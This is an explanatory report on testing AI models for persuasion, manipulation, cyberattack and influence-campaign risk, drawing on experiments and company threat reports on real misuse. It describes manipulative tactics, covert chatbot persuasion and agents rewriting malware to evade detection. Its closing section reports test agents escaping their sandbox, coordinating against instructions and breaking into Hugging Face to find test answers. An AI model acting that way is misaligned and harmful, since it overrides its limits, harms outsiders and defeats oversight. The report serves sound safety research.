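Anthropic wants its next test to reflect the real dynamics of a campaign more closely. It needs that test soon, because a model came near the maximum score on the July version after about two months. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for the November models, lists a section on influence campaigns in that card too. If Anthropic used the same 32-point scale again, Mythos 5.2 could score at most 2.5 points higher than its predecessor in one scenario and 3.5 in the other, so even a perfect score would be little help in judging how much more capable it was.

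Making the simulation larger is one option. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) introduces a framework that simulates influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. It records who acted, their objectives, which simulated users saw each message and how the users' beliefs changed. Such records could show where a campaign failed, which a single score out of 32 can't. For example, a tester could see that one model's posts reached few users, while another's reached many but didn't change their beliefs.

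But in IO Factory, the researcher configures the simulated users' beliefs. If the researcher sets users to change their minds after seeing a claim five times, a campaign that repeats itself will succeed because of that assumption. Adding users makes the measurement more precise, but it doesn't make the assumption more accurate, so it can't show whether a model reaches Tier 2. A developer could still usefully compare two models under the same assumptions.

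Testers could learn more by separately measuring how much a model helps someone run a campaign and how much the campaign affects its audience. For the first, experienced people and novices could run the same simulated campaigns with and without the model. This would provide the missing baseline and an uplift ratio, and it would be fairly safe because no real audience would see the posts. To measure the effect on an audience, researchers could have consenting participants spend a few weeks on a closed platform where an agent promoted harmless positions on invented local issues. They could measure what participants believed and what they chose to discuss, then measure both again a month later. A large effect would be hard to dismiss, but a small one would not prove that the model was safe, because people who know they are in a study may be more suspicious than ordinary users.

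## How well do models persuade and manipulate people?

Anthropic's simulated campaigns can't show whether a model would change a real person's mind, so other researchers have had models talk to real people. Most of their experiments measure persuasion in general, while the developers' thresholds concern manipulation, which is narrower.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what someone believes or does. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers a person facts and reasons and leaves that person free to weigh them, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's summary of the research, contrasts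 a model that gives someone the facts for a good healthcare decision with one that frightens them into a bad one.

This definition depends on the method rather than the result. Akbulut and colleagues therefore separate *process harm*, which manipulation causes even when it fails, from *outcome harm*, which depends on what the person ends up believing or doing. The EU's AI Act puts more weight on outcomes, since it bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Testers can look for manipulative tactics in a transcript, but they need human participants to measure outcomes.

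The distinction between persuasion and manipulation is hard to apply. A model that defends a policy with thirty factual claims, nine of them false, appears to be offering evidence, but it may mislead people as badly as an appeal to fear would. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on whether the model misrepresented the facts deliberately, which is hard to establish for a language model.

### The standard experiment

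In nearly all the experiments, researchers measure a person's belief or choice, let the person talk with a model instructed to change it, and measure it again. They compare the change with that in a control group, because people can answer the same question slightly differently the second time.

Suppose a thousand people rate their support for a higher fuel tax from 0 to 100, and the average is 45. Half then talk to a model that argues for the tax, and the other half talk to one about gardening. Afterwards the averages are 56 and 46, so the persuasive effect is 56 − 46 = 10 points. That could mean that everyone who heard the argument moved by ten points, or that a fifth of them moved by fifty, so it doesn't show that the model converted 10% of people.

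As in other uplift trials, the result depends on the control group. If a model argues for a tax, comparing its users with people who chatted about gardening measures the whole effect of the argument, while comparing them with people who read a leaflet in favour of the tax measures only what the conversation added.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). In the policy task, people gave their view of a national policy. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health task they chose between two dietary supplements. The researchers had invented the funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

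About a third of the participants only read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest had a conversation of at least five turns with Gemini, which the researchers had given a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. For half of these people, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics ("explicit steering"). For the other half, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation ("non-explicit steering").

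The researchers also tested whether participants would act on their new views. They could make a commitment that cost nothing, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. They could also give up some of their bonus pay to support a campaign group, invest in their chosen funds or try the supplement.

| Subject | Existing belief strengthened | Belief reversed | Free commitment | Commitment of money |
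|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both beat the cards, explicit steering by more | Both beat the cards | No significant difference | Both beat the cards |
| Health | Non-explicit steering did worse than the cards | Only explicit steering beat the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |

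The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they appeared to contain reviews from other users, and this made the model look weaker by comparison. In finance, talking to the model may have helped people understand the funds better than the cards did. Some of the measured effect could therefore be rational persuasion, since the researchers counted every change of belief towards the model's goal, however the model produced it.

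Results also differed between countries, most of all in India. Participants there were more likely to make a commitment in the policy and health tasks, even though the experiments strengthened fewer of their beliefs. A developer that tests only on British and American volunteers could miss this difference.

### Tactics used against effect achieved

Akbulut and colleagues separate *propensity*, or how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from *efficacy*, or how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. To measure propensity, they had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

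The model used these tactics more than three times as often under explicit steering, but it was no more effective in the policy task. Counting tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people. An operator may also gain little by telling a model to be manipulative, at least on policy questions, because just giving it a goal works about as well.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to move when it maligned a group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they examined. The model may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting it, which could make guilt look counterproductive even if it helped to persuade them.

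### Results for successive Gemini models

Google has used this method to decide whether its models are near its manipulation threshold, which a model reaches if it has a systematic and substantial effect in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people in Britain. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the cards on most measures but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google judged that it was not near the alert threshold. However, it used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even without instructions to persuade anyone.

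Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes of belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and again places the model below the alert threshold. At that ratio, if 20% of the people who read the cards changed their minds, about 47% of those who talked to the model would have done so; if 50% of the card readers did, the figure would be about 78%. These are large effects, and the model card doesn't give the odds ratio that would trigger an alert. In August, another Google DeepMind model card (2026) reported that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached a critical level in any area.

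The finding that Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective than its predecessor is weak reassurance. Only 421 of the 610 people were in the chatbot condition. Even with 421 people for each model, the true difference would have to be about ten percentage points, such as 40% against 50%, for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test also measured behaviour through petitions and donations, and all its participants were British. Four months later, Google's own researchers reported that results from one country or subject may not hold in another, and that the model was most effective in finance.

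### Many claims, some of them false

AISI has led much larger experiments on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 19 models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. A conversation shifted people's views more than a 200-word message from the same model did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

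The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective, moving people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people have feared, never added more than one point.

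Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, but the most persuasive models also made less accurate claims. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62% of them were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. That is roughly ten false claims per conversation in the first case and about two in the second.

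The false claims do not seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The inaccuracy seems instead to be a by-product of making so many claims. If so, making a model more truthful would protect people from false beliefs but might not make it much less persuasive.

Larger models persuaded people better, but how developers trained a model after its initial training could matter more. The researchers estimated that ten times the computing power would add 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, whereas two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. They also made a small open-weight Llama model about as persuasive as the older of those two versions by using a second model to choose among its possible replies. An operator whose requests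 a leading company refuses may therefore lose little persuasive power by using a small model instead.

### Against debaters and canvassers

These results don't show whether a model is more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) compared the two directly. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with either a model or a human, without being told which.

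The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best of the experts could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. After losing to the models, 43 of the 56 came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their own conversations.

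| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | The models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they could write and how quickly. They averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters. This is better evidence than the correlations in the earlier study because the researchers assigned the limit to conversations at random. But they limited length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

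In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the model raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The estimate of the model's 14.7 pence lead is much more precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Canvassers presumably do most of their usual work by voice, so having to type may have put them at a disadvantage.

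### How long do the effects last?

In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Participants in the comparison with human experts were contacted again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

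So most of the effect fades, though it is notable that any remains after a single conversation of about 14 minutes. The fading matters a lot to someone trying to change a country's politics over several years, but less the day before an election, and hardly at all to a fraudster who needs only one payment.

### Would people have these conversations unpaid?

Participants in these experiments were paid to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose the subject themselves. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice input and other features of commercial chatbots, and recruited registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

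For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever it could bring up the subject naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The open conversation raised support for the side the chatbot argued by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion raised it by 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, which isn't statistically significant. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which was just significant, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The percentage-point figures are changes in the share of people supporting a position, so they aren't comparable with the points on a 0–100 scale in the Hackenburg experiments.

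The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economics story to the service, which raised the share to 60% by the end, but the chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Basic income was also an easier subject to bring up than abortion or immigration, because people talk to chatbots about work and money far more often.

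The covert chatbot's small effect is only partly due to how rarely it made its arguments. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for people who received the arguments because they were in the covert group, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

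Timing probably widened the gap too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, but people in the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks before they were surveyed. Among people who had a suitable opening within a day of the final survey, receiving the arguments had an estimated effect about two-fifths as large as the open conversation's. This suggests that the covert arguments were not as weak as the headline figures imply, though the comparison is not fully reliable because people's own behaviour determined who was included.

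The study is most relevant to the fear that a company might secretly steer its own users. Someone running false accounts can start a conversation himself instead of waiting for a chatbot user to mention the economy, but he has to get strangers to reply. If an open conversation raises support by 21 points but only 2% of the people he contacts will have one, average support among everyone he contacts rises by about 0.4 points. A more persuasive model can increase the effect of each conversation, but the share of people willing to have one may depend more on the platform, the pretext and people's patience.

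### What does the operator gain?

All these experiments measure the effect on the target. To estimate the operator's uplift, we have to compare the model with what the operator would otherwise use, such as their own messages, a hired persuader or a piece of propaganda. The two Hackenburg studies allow rough estimates, which divide the immediate effect of a conversation with a model by the effect of the alternative.

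| What the operator would otherwise use | Approximate uplift ratio |
|---|---|
| An untrained person writing in a chat | 2.7 |
| A professional canvasser writing in a chat | 1.9 |
| An elite debater writing in a chat | 1.6 |
| A 200-word message written by a model | 1.4 to 1.5 |

A model is therefore a clear improvement on a novice and a smaller improvement on an expert. The last row uses an AI-written message as the alternative, but models write propaganda about as well as people do, so that message is probably a fair guide to what a competent writer could achieve.

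The first three ratios may be too high. The researchers didn't let the human persuaders type while they waited for a reply. They also stopped them from pasting text into the chat, to make sure they weren't using AI. A real propagandist could prepare long, well-researched answers in advance and paste them in. Since the models' advantage seems to come from volume and speed, this could reduce it considerably.

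None of the experiments included an operator, either. Researchers who understood persuasion wrote the instructions, and a novice might write worse ones. The *Science* study suggests that this matters fairly little, because simply telling the model to be persuasive achieved about 79% of the effect of the best strategy. Novices usually lose more through lack of skill. In the hacking experiments, for example, people with chatbots often did badly because they asked for the wrong thing.

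Models' advantage over human debaters is much larger in cost than in persuasiveness. At the debaters' basic rate of £30 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs £7. Six replies of 294 words come to about 2,400 tokens, or roughly ten US cents at the price of Claude Fable 5.2, excluding the cost of processing the conversation and any hidden reasoning. The model can also hold thousands of conversations at once. Someone who could afford to hire one debater could therefore pay for roughly a hundred times as many conversations with a model, each somewhat more persuasive, though they might not find enough people to take part.

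### From opinions to harmful acts

Making someone slightly more favourable to a policy doesn't show that a model could get them to hand over a password or send their savings to a stranger. Experiments use harmless, low-stakes substitutes for such acts, such as donations, and even these don't closely follow changes in opinion. In Google DeepMind's policy task, the model changed people's beliefs but did not significantly increase their donations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. They therefore gave the fundraising model a different strategy, focusing on what a donation would achieve.

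Policy experiments could overstate the danger of fraud, because people guard their savings more carefully than their views on an unfamiliar policy or a £1 bonus they have just received. They could also understate it, because a fraudster can use threats, a false identity and weeks of feigned affection, while most of these models argued openly for a position in a single session. King writes that Google is looking for ethical ways to test discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be more susceptible, and plans to study audio, video and agents.

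Models may also refuse to persuade people towards obvious harm. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of how often models try to persuade, not whether they succeed. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases on unambiguously harmful topics. The rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were later close to zero, while Gemini's got worse.

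Averages are also a poor guide to fraud, because a fraudster needs only a few victims. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would send money to an ordinary fraudster and three in 1,000 would send it to a model. An experiment with 1,000 people in each group would probably find no significant difference, but a fraudster who contacted a million people would gain 2,000 more victims by using the model.

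## Do test scores predict real attacks and propaganda?

The figure of 2,000 extra victims in the last example depends on the assumption that the fraudster has a million people to contact. Persuasion experiments can't supply that number, just as hacking tests can't show how many people will try to break into a hospital next year. To estimate harm from a test score, researchers also need information about the attackers, their targets and how much each successful attack harms the victim. Some researchers build models that estimate these things from test scores and expert judgement. Others, mostly investigators at the AI companies, look at what people have done with AI.

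### Where AI cuts an attacker's costs

A company's security team can't learn what to do differently from a high score on a hacking challenge. In the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) therefore ask which stages of an attack AI makes easier. They use a standard seven-stage attack chain, which starts with researching the target and ends with the attacker carrying out their goal.

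Economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Rodriguez and colleagues adapt this method to track how much effort a basket of typical attacks takes as models improve. They chose seven attack chains for the basket, drawing on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on Google's records of other incidents. To find the bottlenecks, the stages that hold attackers up, they consider the time, labour and knowledge each stage takes and how hard it is to repeat against many targets.

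Suppose an attack takes 240 hours: 20 to research the target, 200 to find and exploit a flaw, and 20 for everything else. A model that does 90% of the research saves 18 hours, or 7.5% of the total, while one that halves the time spent on the flaw saves 100 hours, or 42%. Testers who want to know whether attacks will become more common should therefore concentrate on how well a model finds and exploits flaws, even if it scores much better at research.

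Rodriguez and colleagues then wrote 50 new challenges covering different stages of an attack and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved 12, none of them among the 12 hardest, and succeeded in 16% of 1,270 attempts. They concluded that the model could neither carry out a whole attack nor help much with a high-impact one. This result is badly out of date as a measure of what AI can do, since later models have taken over entire simulated company networks. Their criticism of other tests is less dated. They argued that testers had concentrated on finding and exploiting flaws and had neglected how well a model could avoid detection and keep its access. In December 2026, AISI's hardest range still had no security team watching it.

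The framework is less useful for judging the danger from novices. The researchers judged which attacks were likely from Google's analysis of established hacking groups, many of which work for governments. A novice may get stuck at a stage that these groups find trivial. The framework also doesn't estimate how many more attacks would follow if a stage became easier.

### Nine models of cyber risk

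Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attempt that estimate. The project, led by the organisation SaferAI, covers nine kinds of cyberattack, and for each one it calculates the economic damage to expect in a year:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Here is an invented example of how a new model might change the result.

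| | Without the model | With the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 300 | 1.5 times |
| Attempts by each per year | 5 | 8 | 1.6 times |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 times |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | None |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $36 million | 3.6 times |

None of the three changes looks alarming on its own, but together they multiply the number of successful attacks by 3.6 (1.5 × 1.6 × 1.5), from 20 a year to 72.

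A test can help fill in only one of these rows, the chance that an attempt succeeds. A trial with human participants might find that people succeed 1.5 times as often with the model, though probably on a practice network that nobody was defending. Somebody has to estimate the other rows. The number of attackers depends on how many people want to attack and how much they fear getting caught, the number of attempts depends on their time and money, and the damage depends mostly on the victim.

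Errors in the estimates multiply too. If experts could agree only that each of the three factors would rise by between 1.2 and 2 times, the expected harm could range from about $17 million to $80 million. The factors also affect each other. The hundred new attackers are probably less skilled than the original two hundred, or they would have been attacking already. If they succeed in 1% of their attempts while the others succeed in 3%, the total is 56 successes and $28 million in harm, rather than $36 million.

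Murray and colleagues first used past cases and security firms' data to estimate the four factors for each kind of attack with little or no AI. For one of the nine scenarios, they then asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how the factors would change as models solved harder tasks on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The experts gave their estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The link between scores and harm therefore rests on judgement, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues proposed basing it on the results of past trials.

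Each expert gave a range for every factor. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and multiplied them, which produced a range for the total harm. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI available at the time than without it, and it rose considerably again for a model that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor accounted for most of the increase.

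The risk models also showed no consistent tendency for AI to help less skilled attackers more, although less skilled participants did gain more in most of the experiments with people. Both findings can be right because the experiments measured performance, while the risk models measure damage. A small improvement for a professional gang that attacks large companies could cause more damage than a big improvement for thousands of beginners who attack small ones.

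The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, but the disagreement is still a problem because tests provide the least information about quantities. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts. On quantities, they often predicted much less uplift and were more certain of their answers. Where no human panel made its own estimates, a narrow range may reflect the language models' confidence more than real knowledge.

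Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. That seems right, so a developer couldn't yet use the method to decide whether a model is safe to release. The method is more useful for finding where experts disagree. If two experts agree about the chance of success but one expects ten times as many attackers, a better hacking benchmark won't resolve their disagreement. The method also gives the same estimate for any two AI models that solve every task in a benchmark, even if one is far more dangerous.

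### What attackers have done

Investigators at AI companies can see some misuse directly, because attackers type their plans into the companies' products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack instead of just answering questions. People still chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need advanced skills to carry out sophisticated attacks.

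In spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political motives) used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The campaign ran for a month on stolen access keys, so other people paid for the AI. The hacktivist directed agents that scouted targets, reviewed code and checked findings. The campaign breached at least 14 of 42 organisations. One theft yielded about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined the stolen material with data from older breaches and published a service that let users search by name for people connected with the targeted movement.

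This is roughly what one would expect from the AI-alone tests. The work the hacktivist's agents did against real organisations was comparable to what agents had done on RAND's challenges and AISI's ranges.

The case is weaker evidence about novices. Anthropic presents it as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into advanced threats, but doesn't establish what this person could do beforehand. The person ran several agents at once and had a custom tool for finding exposed keys, so they may have known a fair amount already. The same doubt applies to a Chinese-speaking espionage group in the report. Two of its members were undergraduates, but they were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company.

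OpenAI's reports from 2026 add little on this question. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, covers scams, influence operations and an apparent attempt to approach American officials by email, but not breaking into networks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published a few months earlier, describes a cyber actor who used AI to make an existing way of working more efficient. In Anthropic's cases, by contrast, attackers built their operations around agents. Attackers may have changed in the meantime, or the two companies may attract different ones.

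The real cases match the test results less well on avoiding detection, where models have generally done worse than at breaking in. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report, which the company links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, set up agents to check whether security products detected its malicious software and, if so, to rewrite it until they no longer did. This suggests that a low evasion score is poor reassurance when the user is an expert, though it doesn't show that a model can avoid detection by itself, because skilled people designed the system. The case also supports Rodriguez and colleagues' complaint that testers had neglected this stage of an attack.

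Anthropic also found that in several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Automation made attacks faster and cheaper, but it didn't determine how bad they were. This is a problem for thresholds that depend heavily on what a model can do unaided, such as Anthropic's own Tier 2 and OpenAI's Critical level, because a model could fall well short of both and still help a competent criminal do great damage.

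### Many articles, few readers

For influence operations, both companies use the Breakout Scale, which sorts campaigns into six categories by how far they spread. In Category One, the content stays on a single platform. In higher categories it spreads further, for example to several platforms or into the mainstream media. The scale doesn't measure whether a campaign changed anyone's mind.

Anthropic traced one operation to a digital advertising agency in France. The agency used Claude to write original stories and to rewrite real ones with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites, each with made-up reporters and a matching account on X. More than 250 other fake accounts commented on the material. Writing that many 750-word articles would cost less than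 $400 even at the price of Claude Fable 5.2, a much stronger model than the agency needed. Most of the articles Anthropic found had attracted little visible engagement, and the company put the operation in Category Two.

That result is typical. Anthropic describes nine influence cases and rates eight of them: one in Category One, three each in Categories Two and Three, and one in Category Four. The Category Four operation had a radio station in the Central African Republic to broadcast its material. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) puts two China-linked campaigns in Category One because most of their posts got little or no response.

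OpenAI's February report describes something close to a natural experiment, in which one operation posted comments that ChatGPT had written in a single batch. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the text.

This agrees with the earlier evidence that models make propaganda much cheaper but not much more persuasive. But researchers gave participants the articles, whereas the French agency had to find its own readers and mostly failed. A model that raised agreement by 19 points among readers would have almost no effect on a country where only one person in 100,000 saw the article.

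Some campaigns did have an impact. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation and an Iranian one. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated them 5 and 4 respectively on the six-point scale, and that it had never reported such high-impact campaigns.

The Russians apparently controlled a research centre in Latin America whose supposed leader was a fake persona. They also spread forged audio clips, including one released during protests in Bolivia. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and got almost 100 articles into about a dozen real outlets, although the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

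Neither rating measures the model's writing. The Russian accounts seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also used it to make fake leaked documents. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, produced much of what the research centre published. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a similar case, involving a self-described community of experts called the International Burke Institute. ChatGPT wrote posts promoting the institute, but not the articles on its website. OpenAI checked 36 of those articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. The campaign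 reached the lower end of Category Three.

NPR adds that the campaigns that placed stories in established outlets seem to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Anthropic's simulated influence campaign tests only the use of fake accounts. A model could score 32 out of 32 on it and still be unable to get a story past an editor, while a model that did badly could be good at inventing a plausible journalist. Adding editors to the simulation, perhaps played by real journalists, would make it more like the campaigns that seem to have reached more people.

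### Fraud and recruitment

Threat reports are particularly valuable for studying the manipulation of individuals, because researchers can't ethically stage a realistic trial. OpenAI's February report describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers bought social media ads that led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the victims for larger and larger payments. The scammers' messages suggest they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

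OpenAI believes the targeted advertisements were one of the main reasons the scam attracted people. That fits the suspicion that a manipulator's hardest problem is getting people to answer the first message. The scammers solved that problem by buying advertisements rather than by using AI, so a better model might have made their conversations more effective without bringing in many more victims.

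In another case, a model clearly supplied a skill that its user lacked. Anthropic found someone working in Chinese who was trying to recruit informants in Syria, apparently in line with the priorities of Chinese state security, but who knew no Arabic. Claude wrote the recruitment messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and checked whether the deception sounded right, though it refused some of the worst requests, such as help with covert interrogation. It let the user hold conversations they couldn't have held before, which is a far larger gain than a few points of persuasiveness. Most persuasion experiments miss this kind of uplift because their participants and researchers share a language.

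### What the cases can't show

Each company sees only the misuse of its own models. Anthropic usually can't track an influence operation once the material leaves its platform, and then has to rely on public information and other companies' data. Attackers often use several models, and no developer can watch someone misuse an open-weight model on a private computer. A fall in reported cases could therefore mean that attackers have given up or that they have switched to open-weight models.

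The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its examples are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. If ten unskilled people broke into companies with Claude's help, a report on those ten would look the same whether 20 people had tried or 1,000 had, but the success rate would be 50% in one case and 1% in the other. The hacktivist is in the report because the campaign went well, so the 14 break-ins out of 42 aren't comparable to a model's success rate on a cyber range.

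Selection can also make AI look less dangerous. Anthropic shut down several influence operations before they could build an audience, which partly explains their small reach. The figures omit operators who were careful enough to escape notice, and they may be the most competent.

Some of the evidence comes from progress reports that scam workers and propagandists use chatbots to write for their bosses, and these workers have reason to exaggerate their results. Investigators can sometimes check the claims, as OpenAI did when it matched the Russian operation's activities with published fact-checks and official denials.

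The cases also lag behind the tests. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by illicit means, none of the misuse that Anthropic reports involved Fable or Mythos models, so the cases can't confirm or refute what testers found in those models. They may never do so, because a developer that gets an alarming score restricts the model, and if the restrictions work, the predicted attacks won't happen even if the test was accurate.

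The hardest thing to establish is what attackers would have done without AI. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by asking how much AI added to an operation's speed, scale and depth, but it has no control group. When it observes that one person did the work of a team, it can't check how much the same person would have done with ordinary tools.

One refusal gives a rough indication of how a propaganda campaign fares without a model's help. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. Some matching posts had appeared online, though few people engaged with them. ChatGPT's help with planning was evidently not essential for this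 user. But the user seems to have belonged to an organisation with hundreds of staff and its own locally run models, so the episode is weak evidence of how a refusal would affect a novice working alone. It also doesn't show whether the campaign would have gone better with ChatGPT's plan.

The companies could make this evidence much more useful by publishing totals as well as individual cases. For each model, they could estimate how many people tried to use it for an intrusion, how many targets each person attacked and how many break-ins followed. Researchers could use these figures to replace some of the guesses about attackers and attempts in models like those of Murray and colleagues. They could also check whether break-ins became more common after the release of a model that had scored much higher on cyber ranges, although they would have to allow for any change in its safeguards.

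## What harm can the testing itself do?

In July 2026, AI agents in cyber tests attacked real people and organisations, although nobody had told them to. The testers had switched off some of the safeguards, as they usually do to measure ability, and had set the agents hard hacking tasks. Persuasion studies may also leave participants believing something false, and attackers may learn something useful from published results.

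### Attacks on outsiders

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the set of real software flaws that Anthropic also uses, when the agents got onto the open internet, which they were not supposed to be able to reach. They were also meant to work separately, but they left messages for one another and pooled what they found. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

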